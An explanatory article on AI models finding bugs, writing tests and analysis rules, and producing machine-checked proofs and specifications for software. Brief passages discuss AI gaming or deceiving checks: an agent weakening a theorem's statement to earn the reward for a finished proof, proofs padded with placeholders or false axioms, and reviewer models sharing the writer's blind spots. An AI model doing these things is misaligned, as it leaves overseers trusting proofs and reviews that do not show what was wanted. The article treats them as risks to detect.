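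About a quarter of the failed runs that He and colleagues analysed ran out of time. In another 21%, the agent did not model the flaw properly. One agent planned to follow each path through the code but wrote a rule that only matched the syntax tree and ignored locks and conditions. Too many false positives caused 16% of failures, and rules that fitted the original patch too closely caused about 4%. A further 23% failed because Opus 5 rated the agent's working process inadequate. Some of those rules may still have been useful, since one model's pass rate rose from 39.7% to 48.7% when He and colleagues ignored the requirements about process and normal completion.

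The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed only 13.3% of tasks without the results of compiling and running its rule, and 0.3% when it had to write the rule in one response without tools. He and colleagues caution that other conditions also changed between these runs, but the differences are large. An agent that gets these results can correct a rule that misses the vulnerable code or flags the fixed code.

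CheckerBench includes only tasks that an agent solved at least once in a human-guided trial, so agents might do worse on vulnerabilities in general. However, a company could let an agent try several times and keep a rule that passes. An engineer could then review the first results, as Facebook did for Zoncolan.

### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

In all four uses, if one model writes the code and the same model or a similar one checks it, both may misunderstand the code in the same way. This matters most where automated review replaces human review, as it does for some of the diffs that Meta's RADAR lands.

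The Django example shows how this can happen. The coding agent that wrote Patch 1 assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function, and so did the model that reviewed the patch without the template. The assumption was reasonable, because `format` usually means the built-in, but it was wrong in that file.

A second reviewer adds less protection if its mistakes coincide with those of the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share `p` of defects, and `r` is the correlation between their misses. Then:

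```text
share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)
```

If two reviewers each miss 30% of defects and their misses are unrelated, 9% of defects get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 19.5% get past both. With a correlation of 1, the figure is 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. A company therefore needs to know the correlation as well as each reviewer's miss rate.

None of these studies measured how well a model reviews its own code. Anthropic tested its models on known bugs in established projects, and Ugare and Chandra used Claude models to judge patches from an agent built on Google's Gemini. CheckerBench raises a related concern, because a Claude model judged rules that other Claude models had written. The judge agreed well with people overall, but that does not show whether it was more lenient towards models from its own family.

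The closest measurement comes from *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), which compares two systems that Google runs on new code in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. BigSleep uses a language model to read new changes once a day and write a test case for any bug it finds. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer, continuously generates JavaScript programs and checks for failures.

From April to September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities that led to a fix and Fuzzilli found 37. Only 25% of the bugs overlapped in Google's records. Comparing records tends to underestimate the overlap, and dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put it at roughly 60%. Either way, a substantial share of the bugs could be found by only one of the two approaches, so Groß recommends using both. BigSleep also found faults that might never cause a crash for a fuzzer to detect, such as a broken mechanism for blocking unsafe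 settings.

Becker and colleagues found only modest agreement between their language-model judges and their fixed rules, and took this as a sign that the two complement each other. This is weaker evidence than Groß's, because the two can also disagree when one of them is often wrong. Both studies still support pairing a model with a different kind of checker, but neither shows how much a company gains by pairing two models.

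The main reply to the objection is that people do not have to take a model's output on trust, because anyone can rerun a test or a rule and get a result that does not depend on the model's assessment.

| Use | What someone can check | What may still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs by reading | Whether the reported input triggers the bug | Bugs that the model did not report |
| Judging a patch | Whether the tests agree with the verdict | Behaviour that the tests do not cover |
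| Writing tests for a diff | Whether the test passes before and fails after, and whether the author intended the change | Mistakes that no test exercises |
| Writing analysis rules | Whether the rule separates vulnerable code from fixed code | Variants of the flaw that the rule does not match |

Rerunning works well for identifying false alarms but poorly for finding problems that both the writer and the reviewer miss, because the reviewer produces no report, test or rule to rerun for those problems.

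A test can also repeat the writer's misunderstanding. Suppose the shop wanted free delivery only on orders above 50, and a model read this as 50 or more. It would write code that gives free delivery at exactly 50 and a test that expects the same, so the test would pass. Property tests have the same weakness if the agent that wrote the code also wrote its documentation. Meta's tests have some protection because the old code shows how the program behaved before the model changed it, but a new feature has no earlier behaviour to compare with.

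Someone who knows what the software should do can give the model the information it lacks. In Anthropic's experiment, stating the invariant raised the number of bugs found by code review from 11 to 20 with the same model. Models can also write proofs for a separate proof checker to examine, but a proof still needs a statement of what the code must do.

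## Proving that code meets a specification

A proof can cover every input to a program, and a proof checker can confirm the proof no matter who wrote it. For decades, few companies used such proofs because each took experts months or years to write. AI models now write them in large numbers.

### Preconditions, postconditions and a short proof

The specification of a function usually consists of a precondition, which must hold when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. For the Java `abs` function, a suitable precondition is that the argument `i` is above −2,147,483,648, and the postcondition is that the result is at least 0. The function meets this specification. Because the precondition excludes the one input that causes an overflow, a proof about any caller must show that it never passes that number.

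The line below sets `m` to the larger of two whole numbers.

```c
if (a > b) m = a; else m = b;
```

Suppose the goal is that `m >= a` and `m >= b` at the end, with no precondition. The proof works backwards from the goal. The assignment `m = a` gives `m` the value of `a`, so the goal holds after the assignment exactly when it holds beforehand with `a` in place of `m`. The other branch works the same way with `b`.

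| Branch | Taken when | Goal after replacing `m` |
|---|---|---|
| `m = a` | `a > b` | `a >= a` and `a >= b` |
| `m = b` | `a <= b` | `b >= a` and `b >= b` |

This leaves two statements to prove, which contain no program code at all:

```text
1.  if a > b,   then  a >= a and a >= b
2.  if a <= b,  then  b >= a and b >= b
```

In the first case, `a >= a` holds because every number is at least as large as itself, and `a >= b` follows from `a > b`. In the second, `b >= a` means the same as `a <= b`, and `b >= b` always holds. The program therefore meets its specification for every pair of numbers. Overflow cannot affect the result because the program does no arithmetic.

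If the programmer had swapped the two assignments, the first statement would have become "if `a > b`, then `b >= a` and `b >= b`". That is false when `a` is 1 and `b` is 0, and running the program on those numbers shows the bug. The goal also allows `m` to be larger than both numbers, but whether a specification captures what somebody wanted is a separate problem.

### Loop invariants

Working backwards fails at a loop, because the number of trips may depend on the input. The remedy is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first trip and stays true after each one. The loop that fills a ten-element array with zeros has this invariant:

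```text
0 <= i <= 10, and every element before position i contains 0
```

The proof has three steps:

1. The invariant holds at the start, because `i` is 0 and no elements come before position 0.
2. Each trip preserves it. If the invariant holds and `i < 10`, the body writes 0 at position `i` and then adds 1 to `i`, so every element before the new position contains 0, and `i` is still at most 10.
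3. When the loop ends, `i` is at least 10. The invariant limits it to 10, so all ten elements contain 0.

These steps show that the result is correct if the loop ends. Proving that it ends requires a quantity that decreases on every iteration and cannot decrease forever, such as `10 - i`.

Interval analysis found the first half of this invariant, the range of `i`, automatically. The second half describes the contents of the array, which intervals cannot express. Somebody has to propose such an invariant, and a slightly wrong one makes the proof fail even if the program is correct. A coding agent is well suited to proposing candidates and correcting them after each failure, because a bad guess only means another attempt.

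### Solvers and proof assistants

Dafny, the language Vojdani used for the absolute-value proof, and Verus, a tool for Rust programs, produce statements like the two above and pass them to a constraint solver. The programmer writes the specification next to the code:

```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
{
  if a > b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

To check the first statement, the solver looks for numbers that make it false, with `a > b` and either `a < a` or `a < b`. No such numbers exist, so the statement holds. The programmer writes no proof here, but must supply invariants and hints for larger programs.

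However, the solver's search can be fragile. According to Lean (2026), a presentation from the Lean project, the Z3 solver helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, but proofs about whole programs were too brittle because minor edits to the code broke them. Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3, started Lean in 2013 partly in response.

Lean and Rocq are proof assistants. Someone states a theorem and supplies a proof, often with help from automatic search, and the assistant checks each step. A Lean proof of the first statement can be this short:

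```lean
theorem first_branch (a b : Int) (h : a > b) :
    a ≥ a ∧ a ≥ b :=
  ⟨Int.le_refl a, Int.le_of_lt h⟩
```

The last line has one item for each half of the conclusion. `Int.le_refl` is an existing theorem that every whole number is at most itself. `Int.le_of_lt` turns a strict inequality (`<`) into a non-strict one (`≤`), and `h` is the assumption that `a > b`. Such proofs give the author more control than a solver does, but they take longer to write. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a post from the formal methods company Galois, notes that even experts find them slow and easy to get wrong.

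### Accepting a proof from an untrusted author

Checking a proof doesn't require the insight, luck or heavy computation that finding one may take. In the Lean example, the checker confirms that `Int.le_refl a` proves the first half of the conclusion, that `Int.le_of_lt h` proves the second, and that the two together prove the theorem. Longer proofs use more steps of the same sort.

Lean's kernel, which does this checking, is small compared with the software that searches for proofs. Errors in the search software can waste time, but they can't make a false theorem pass if the kernel is correct. This also holds when an AI model writes the proof, even if the model is careless or trying to deceive. The kernel can reject a bad proof regardless of who wrote it, whereas somebody has to trust a language model's code review or check it again.

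Lean has several independent kernels. The Lean project points out that a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. A solver such as Z3 is much larger than a kernel, and Dafny users normally trust the solver when it reports that no counterexample exists.

The kernel does not prevent all cheating. Lean accepts `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof, with a warning, and an author can add a false axiom, which is an assumption that needs no proof. A recipient therefore does not have to read the proof, but must confirm that it has no placeholders, check its list of axioms and read the theorem's statement.

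In a large example from mathematics, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Lean's checker accepted Claude's proof, which depends only on three standard axioms. A comparison with the statement in Lean's mathematical library confirmed that it proves the right theorem.

Software needs one more check, because a theorem about a program does not cover the other software that the program depends on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a researcher fuzzed a Lean implementation of the compression library zlib and found no memory errors in the application code over 105 million executions. The researcher did find two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that a compiled Lean program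 uses.

### What proofs used to cost

The best-known proved system is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware). Its developers proved functional correctness, meaning that the C code always behaves as a more abstract description of the kernel allows. The proof rules out crashes and establishes what the kernel will do in every situation.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives the following figures for the original project.

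| | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines |
| C code covered by the proof | 7,500 lines |
| Assembly code, not covered | 600 lines |
| Proof, written by hand | 200,000 lines |
| Design, documentation, programming and proof | about 25 person-years |

That is about 27 lines of proof per verified line of C, and 300 verified lines per person-year. The 25 person-years include new research and new tools, so a second kernel would have taken less work. Even so, few companies could justify that much work for code they change every day.

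The proof also assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct, according to the research article *seL4*. A compiler bug could have produced a faulty kernel from correct C. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code does. Another remedy is to prove the compiler itself correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, an optimising C compiler with a proof in Rocq, as one of the first major successes of large-scale software verification.

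Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, judged proof worth the effort for some central components. It rebuilt the engine that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud, used Dafny to prove that the new version meets a specification, and put it into service in 2024. An error in the engine could expose customers' data or lock customers out, and the engine's job is narrow enough to specify precisely.

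AWS has also supported proofs about code that it shares with others. In November 2024, it and the Rust Foundation launched a contest to verify Rust's standard library, as described in the foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. Rust's compiler prevents most memory errors, but its guarantees don't cover code marked `unsafe`, and the standard library contains a lot of it. A proof about that code benefits every program that uses the library, so the effort is easier to justify than for a single application.

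### Proofs about a copy of the program

It takes less work to rewrite the program, or part of it, in the proof assistant's language and prove things about the copy. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 5.5 did this for CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. They rewrote its functions in Lean line by line and tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. A second agent then reviewed the work.

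By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed this review, about 16% of CPython. The project had produced 613,318 lines of Lean and 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs were small, but about 55 could crash Python or corrupt its memory from ordinary Python code. Whoever writes a proof must decide what a function does in every case, including odd ones such as when an object changes a dictionary while Python is searching it.

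The theorems apply to the Lean copies, and only tests check whether those copies match the C code that people run. Random tests could easily miss a rare difference, such as the single input on which Vojdani's Dafny and Java functions disagreed.

A second proof can replace the tests. According to category.xyz, engineers working on the Monad blockchain first proved properties of a model of their rules for account balances, and later proved that the C++ function in the real software was equivalent to the model. Starting with a model also let them begin before anyone had written the software, and within a few weeks they found a bug in the design.

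### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working directly on their compiled code rather than on copies. Dino Distefano, who helped create Infer, is one of the study's 15 authors.

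The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. To fuzz a library, its developers write a short entry point that passes generated data to the code they want to test. In C, one might look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_document(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The entry point already contains most of a specification, because it names the code to run and implies that no data should make it fail. The study turned this implication into a theorem, in outline:

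```text
for every input smaller than 64 MB,
the compiled program exits normally
```

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit here means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if a condition is false. Developers who have added assertions therefore get a stronger theorem without writing anything new.

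A fuzzer can test only a tiny fraction of the inputs that claim covers, because the number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. Fuzzing also depends on luck to reach rare cases, such as a length field that matches the size of the data only when a particular option is set. A proof must cover those cases, because the theorem is false if any of them fails.

### Reasoning about compiled code

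The theorems concern machine instructions for RISC-V, a family of processors with a relatively simple instruction set. The reasoning is the same as for source code. Suppose `a` is in register `a0` and `b` is in register `a1`. A compiler might translate the maximum example like this:

```text
      bge  a1, a0, done     # if b >= a, jump to done
      mv   a1, a0           # otherwise copy a into a1
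done:                       # a1 now holds m
```

If the jump happens, `b >= a` and the result is `b`. If it does not, `a > b` and the result is `a`. These are the same two cases as before, but the proof must now use a model of the processor, which describes mathematically how each instruction changes the registers and memory.

Verifying the compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler. It also works for any language that compiles to machine code, and developers don't have to rewrite existing software in a language designed for proofs. Another advantage, according to *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), is that a complete model of a processor's instructions can be smaller than one of a programming language.

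Proofs about compiled code are very long. Compiled code has bytes at numbered addresses instead of variables and data structures, so the proof must recover facts that are obvious in the source. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total in its title. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), a Russian news report, adds that the proofs are in Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

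The total is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. Trustworthy Systems estimated that its proof would make a stack of paper half a metre high, so this one would reach about 450 metres. Nobody will read it, so confidence in the result has to come from Rocq's checker and from people reading the much shorter theorems and the model of the machine. The lengths are a poor guide to the relative difficulty of the two projects, since the seL4 proof covers everything its kernel does and most of these theorems only rule out crashes.

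### Bugs found on the way

An attempt to prove that a program never crashes will fail if some input crashes it. A failed proof can therefore point to a defect, but it may only reflect a poor choice of invariant, and Claude had to find out which. OpenNET reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that Claude prepared fixes for them. Anthropic says that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

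One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and others were logic errors. The libraries were already under continuous fuzzing, which many companies would consider a thorough check, but it had missed these bugs.

Infer's alert on OpenSSL also came from a failed proof, but engineers studied it for hours and could not decide whether the error was possible. Here, Claude can change the code after a failed proof and try again. A completed proof shows that the repaired program cannot fail in the ways the theorem covers, but the repair may still have removed useful behaviour, because an agent can also prevent a crash by deleting a feature.

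Claude proved stronger properties for some programs. According to OpenNET, it proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows RFC 1950, the public standard for that compression format. It also wrote, in Rust, an interpreter for part of Python, and used Verus to prove that the interpreter matches a formal description of CPython's behavior. The proof could not show that the description itself matched CPython, so the researchers then compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

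### What the no-crash theorems leave out

The theorems cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries, an average of about two per library. An entry point calls some of a library's functions, with the settings its author chose. If an application calls a different function or turns on another option, the theorem may not apply. The theorems also don't cover inputs of 64 MB or more, which matters little for web addresses but more for video.

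The model describes one thread running a program in a simplified RISC-V and Linux environment. OpenNET lists several things that it omits:

- *Several threads.* A theorem about one thread cannot rule out data races. Other researchers have proved properties of the compiled code of xv6, a small teaching operating system, on a model with eight processor cores, so the restriction is not inherent in this kind of proof.
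- *Dynamic linking.* Many programs load libraries when they start, and the version they load may differ from the one in the proof.
- *Faulty hardware.* A real processor can depart from its published description, and a memory error can change a value that the program never touched.

Most servers and personal computers do not use RISC-V. Compiling the same source code for another processor produces a different program, and the theorem does not automatically apply to it. A compiler bug might affect only one of the two versions. C also leaves the results of some operations undefined, so a compiler may translate them differently for each processor.

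Eight days after Anthropic announced its result, the security firm Zellic and V12 announced one for x86, the instruction set of most servers. Leip describes a proof about a Linux process that runs a complete x86 program, including glibc, the standard C library. The x86 instruction set is considerably harder to model than RISC-V. Zellic and V12 combined AI models with guidance from human experts, and they aim to develop a method they can reuse for many programs.

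Reusing proofs also matters to a company that merges thousands of diffs a day. A theorem about compiled code covers one exact program, so any edit or compiler update produces a program that needs its own proof. Infer can comment on diffs because it reanalyses only the functions that a change affects. The work of re-proving code would have to shrink in a similar way before a company could require a proof for every diff.

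The largest gap is in the property being proved. In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) separates universal properties, which every program should have, from properties particular to one program. Memory safety is universal, while "every voter can only vote once" is a rule for one program. Universal properties suit automatic proof at large scale because nobody has to write a new specification for each program. But a check for universal properties would pass the `withdraw` function that adds money when a customer withdraws a negative amount, because that function never crashes. It would also pass a function that returns an invoice to the wrong person.

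### Agents that write the program and the proof

Anthropic's study mostly concerns programs that people had already written. An agent could also write new code and prove it correct at the same time. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested how well agents do this on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems in Lean. Each problem has an English description and a human-written reference specification.

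CLEVER has two stages. An agent first turns the problem description into its own formal specification and proves it equivalent to the reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. The best system in the original evaluation completed both stages for one of the 161 problems, with a limit of 600 seconds.

Sosso and colleagues tested three agents that used newer models and tools for searching Lean's library. They also found errors in 80 of the reference specifications. The benchmark's creators accepted that these were errors, so the fairest results exclude the faulty problems.

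| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed both stages, all 161 problems | 55 | 56 | 35 |
| Proved a program against a sound reference, 78 problems | 89.7% | 92.3% | 67.9% |
| Proved a program against its own valid specification, 157 problems | 96.2% | 90.4% | 75.2% |

The first row uses CLEVER's own standard, so it is the closest comparison with the original score of one. The agents had better tools and different time limits, so not all of the improvement comes from the models. The second row best measures whether an agent can prove a program correct when given a good specification. In that row, each agent had one attempt at each problem, and the two strongest scored almost the same.

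The third row counts success in either of two runs. Its evidence is weaker because, although Lean checked the proofs, the agents themselves judged whether the specifications were valid readings of the English. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable.

Few failures came from incorrect programs. In one recurring mistake, an agent set a fixed limit on a program's steps, known as fuel, so that Lean could verify that the program would stop. On large enough inputs, the program ran out of fuel before it reached an answer. Tests on small inputs would have passed, but the agent could not complete the proof.

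Two problems were impossible for a different reason. Proving those programs correct would have meant settling open conjectures about the Collatz sequence, which halves an even number and replaces an odd number `n` with 3`n` + 1, and about prime numbers in the Fibonacci sequence. Ordinary programs for both tasks still work on every input that anyone is likely to try. A company that required a proof for every change would have to decide how to handle such code.

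CLEVER's problems are single functions, and the strongest agents now solve most of those whose reference specifications are sound. Sosso and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks use whole repositories, where each function must meet the preconditions of the functions it calls. They also recommend checking the specifications before using them for scoring. In 34 of the 161 problems, Claude proved a program correct against a reference specification that the audit found faulty.

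## Whether the specification says what was wanted

A proof checker cannot detect faulty specifications like those in CLEVER, because it confirms only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. A checked proof can therefore mislead if the specification allows wrong answers, if the mathematical model differs from the program, or if one of the proof's assumptions does not hold. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and model. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells such work.

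### Postconditions that allow wrong answers

The specification for the maximum example required only that `m >= a` and `m >= b`. This one-line C program meets it for every pair of numbers:

```c
m = INT_MAX;
```

`INT_MAX` is the largest number that an `int` can hold, so it is at least as large as `a` and `b`. The missing clause is that the result must be one of the two inputs:

```text
m >= a  and  m >= b  and  (m == a or m == b)
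```

The one-line program now fails on 3 and 5. The original program still passes, because each of its branches sets `m` to one of the inputs.

Language models leave out clauses like this one. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The generated specification requires the result to be as long as the shortest list, but does not require it to be in the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a function that returned [9] would satisfy this specification.

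Specifications that people write can also guarantee less than a reader might assume. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C function that appends a value to a linked list. Its precondition is that the input is a list without cycles, and its postcondition is that the result is one too. A function that freed every cell and returned an empty list would satisfy both. The specification is enough for someone who cares only about memory errors, but meeting it does not show that the function adds anything to the list.

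### Hypotheses that nothing satisfies

Logicians call an "if" statement vacuous when its condition is impossible. Such a statement is always true, so a function with an impossible precondition meets any postcondition.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found a vacuous statement by giving a deliberately wrong step to Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. The step was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since 5 × 9 = 45. Kimina's translation amounted to this:

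```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol `ℕ` makes `x` a natural number. The natural powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on. None equals 5, so the false claim becomes provable. When the step gave the correct answer, Kimina correctly made `x` a real number.

Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. To measure it, they took 12,784 steps from human-checked mathematical solutions and had a model make each one wrong. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover could prove the translation of a wrong step, the translation had changed the step's meaning.

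All four systems trained specially for translation often made silent corrections. The system that best translated correct steps made the most silent corrections on the three harder problem sets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made far fewer. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the corrections are a side effect of training systems to produce correct Lean proofs. The test covers mathematical steps, so it does not measure how often silent corrections occur in program specifications.

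Fully vacuous specifications seem to be rare for programs. Wang and colleagues checked 7,081 model-written specifications that Verus had accepted together with a program and a proof. Only 104 of them had an impossible precondition or a postcondition that was always true.

### How often models get specifications right

A fairer test is whether a specification accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the descriptions of 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and asked for a precondition and postcondition in Verus for each. They turned each specification into runnable code and tried it on valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs. Many cases came from inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. A specification passed only if it classified every case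 correctly.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate a weak postcondition with a search for the first position of a number in a sorted list. The faulty postcondition requires only that the returned position holds the right number. In the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], it accepts position 3 for the number 20, although the first 20 is at position 1. Other specifications omitted conditions on the input or rejected correct answers. *VERINA* (2025), an earlier benchmark, recorded similar faults, including a precondition that was simply `True` and a postcondition that allowed a number to begin with a zero.

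Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a passing specification for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. Newer models would probably do better. Agarwal and colleagues also looked at 187 problems that had only one right answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written an incorrect specification. The model solved 153 of them in Python, so it often understood a problem well enough to program a solution but not to write a correct specification.

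The VerusEval and VeriFast studies give lower headline figures, but they count different things.

| Study | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Specifications that gave the right verdict on every test case | 21.5% to 77.8%, depending on the model |
| Wang and colleagues | Specifications accepted by Verus that also passed three checks of their meaning | 42.3% |
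| Fan and colleagues | C functions that VeriFast could verify with the model's annotations | 31.4% |
| Fan and colleagues | Preconditions and postconditions at least as strong as the requirements | 92% |

Wang and colleagues checked each accepted specification for vacuity, ran it on test cases, and tried to prove it equivalent to a reference specification. At least one check flagged 53.5% of the specifications. For more than half of those, the only evidence was a failed equivalence proof, which may reflect the limits of the prover. About 24% of all accepted specifications had a better-established fault, usually a concrete case where the specification and the reference gave different results. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 4, which are now old.

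Fan and colleagues tested three older models with VeriFast, a verifier for C that is based on separation logic and needs many hints about how a program uses memory. They gave each model 303 functions in three versions each, and VeriFast verified 855 of the 2,727 results, or 31.4%. That rate measures success at proving, not whether the specifications were faithful. In a sample of failures, 94% of the errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge of verifiers like VeriFast.

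People also compared the models' preconditions and postconditions with the requirements and judged 116 of the 2,727 pairs weaker. In 114 of those cases, the requirements were in ordinary language. Models rarely weakened a specification that was already formal.

### Specifications that repeat the code's mistake

A model that writes a specification by reading the code may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. For the `withdraw` function, it might write that if `amount` is at most `balance`, the result is `balance - amount`. The function meets this specification for every input, including the negative withdrawals that create money. Nothing in the code shows that `amount` should never be negative.

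*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this danger by having models write specifications for incorrect programs. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was valid in form and consistent with the requirements. Many of the others failed verification, which at least signals a problem. Specifications that would let a verifier accept an incorrect program were less common. They arose more often because the faulty code misled the model than because the model wrote a specification that was too weak.

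Training can make this worse. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof gets the same reward for weakening the statement as for fixing the bug.

### When the model is not the program

Engineers often check a concurrent or distributed system by describing it in TLA+, a language for specifying the states a system can be in and the steps it can take. A model checker then explores the possible sequences of steps. The results apply to the description, which may differ from the software.

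In SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, researchers asked Claude to write a specification of Etcd, a database that uses the published Raft algorithm to keep copies of its data on several servers in agreement. The result passed a syntax check and ran in the model checker, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper, with little about how Etcd works.

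The researchers' benchmark is designed to detect this. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, ask models to describe real systems and apply four automatic checks. SIGOPS gives more recent scores for leading models on the benchmark's eleven systems:

| Check | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Is the description valid TLA+? | Near 100% for most models |
| Runtime | Can the model checker run it without errors? | 30% to 92%, depending on the model |
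| Conformance | Does it allow the steps recorded in runs of the real system? | About 46% on average |
| Invariants | Do the properties expected of the system hold? | About 41% on average |

Claude Sonnet's description of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, failed the conformance check in two ways. When a ZooKeeper server receives a new vote from another server during an election, it overwrites the old one. The description kept both votes, so it allowed states that ZooKeeper never reaches. It also ignored messages from a later round of the election, whereas a real server moves to that round and then processes the message. The description therefore left out states that occur in every election, and a proof about it could not rule out bugs in those states.

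These scores are for models working without an agent's tools. SIGOPS reports that Specula, an agent the same researchers built for this work, gets full marks for conformance and invariants. *Specula* (2026) reports that the agent, running with Claude Opus 4.8, found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems. All of them could be reproduced in the real code, so errors in the descriptions did not produce false alarms.

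An inaccurate description of a program can still be useful for finding bugs, because someone can confirm each bug in the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus cite Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code. He had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise, mostly in Lean, a software kit for building agents, and obtained 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. But a search that finds no bugs is evidence about the program only if the description matches it.

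### The buffer overflow beneath a proof

The trusted base of a proof is everything the proof does not cover that must work correctly for the result to hold. For a compiled Lean program, it includes the compiler, runtime, operating system and hardware.

The overflow in Lean's runtime came from a function that reserves memory for arrays. It adds 24 bytes for a header to the size that the program requests. A 64-bit machine keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2⁶⁴, so the largest possible request produces a tiny reservation:

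```text
24 + (2^64 - 1)  =  2^64 + 23,  which the machine stores as 23
```

The program then reads the file's contents into those 23 bytes and overwrites the memory beyond them. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 156-byte ZIP file that listed an enormous size for its contents triggered the fault. The fault was present in every version of Lean up to that time, so it could have affected any Lean program that reserved such an array.

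The other bug was in the library's code for opening ZIP archives, which had no theorems. The code did not check the size stated in the file and ran out of memory trying to reserve several exabytes.

Under one of the library's main theorems, compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for any data below one gigabyte. On its own, this would also be true if both functions returned their input unchanged. It also doesn't cover files that another program created, which is what an attacker would send. The library has further theorems about its compression format, but none covered the archive reader.

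The proofs still appear to have been worthwhile, since the AI agent ran the fuzzers without information about them and found no memory errors in the Lean code itself. Earlier fuzzing of the C compiler CompCert similarly found bugs in its unproved front end but none in its proved optimisations.

### Translating the source mechanically

One way to make a model match its program is to generate the model from the source with fixed rules. Each rule gives the meaning, in the proof assistant, of one language construct, such as an assignment or a loop. If every rule is correct, a proof by induction on the program's structure shows that the translation of the whole program is correct. CompCert's developers used this approach for a compiler.

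Tolmach and Klaus point out that mechanical translation also makes mistakes easier to repair, because correcting one rule fixes every program that uses it. A model's translations have to be corrected one at a time. The drawback is the initial work of defining the language precisely and proving or testing the translator. Until someone proves it correct, the translator is part of the trusted base.

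### Running the model beside the program

An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus call this differential fuzzing. It requires an executable model and, like any testing, can miss rare differences.

A distributed system needs a different comparison because the same input can lead to different results depending on timing. SysMoBench adds logging to the real system, runs it, and splits the log into short records, each containing a step and the state before and after it. The model checker then tests whether the description allows each recorded step. A failure identifies the step that the description gets wrong, such as keeping an old ZooKeeper vote.

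This method cannot test code that did not run. In one test of a lock, the log contained no examples of one way of acquiring it, so the comparison could not check that operation. Code also changes after the comparison. Davis's *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* describes trying to test whether two of the database company's products matched their TLA+ specifications, and raises the question of how to keep the code and specifications consistent as the code changes.

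### Planting bugs to test the specification

Neither of those checks can reveal that a specification is too weak. For that, someone has to try wrong answers on it. With the inputs 3 and 5, the two versions of the maximum specification give these verdicts:

| Proposed result | Correct? | Original specification | With the missing clause |
|---|---|---|---|
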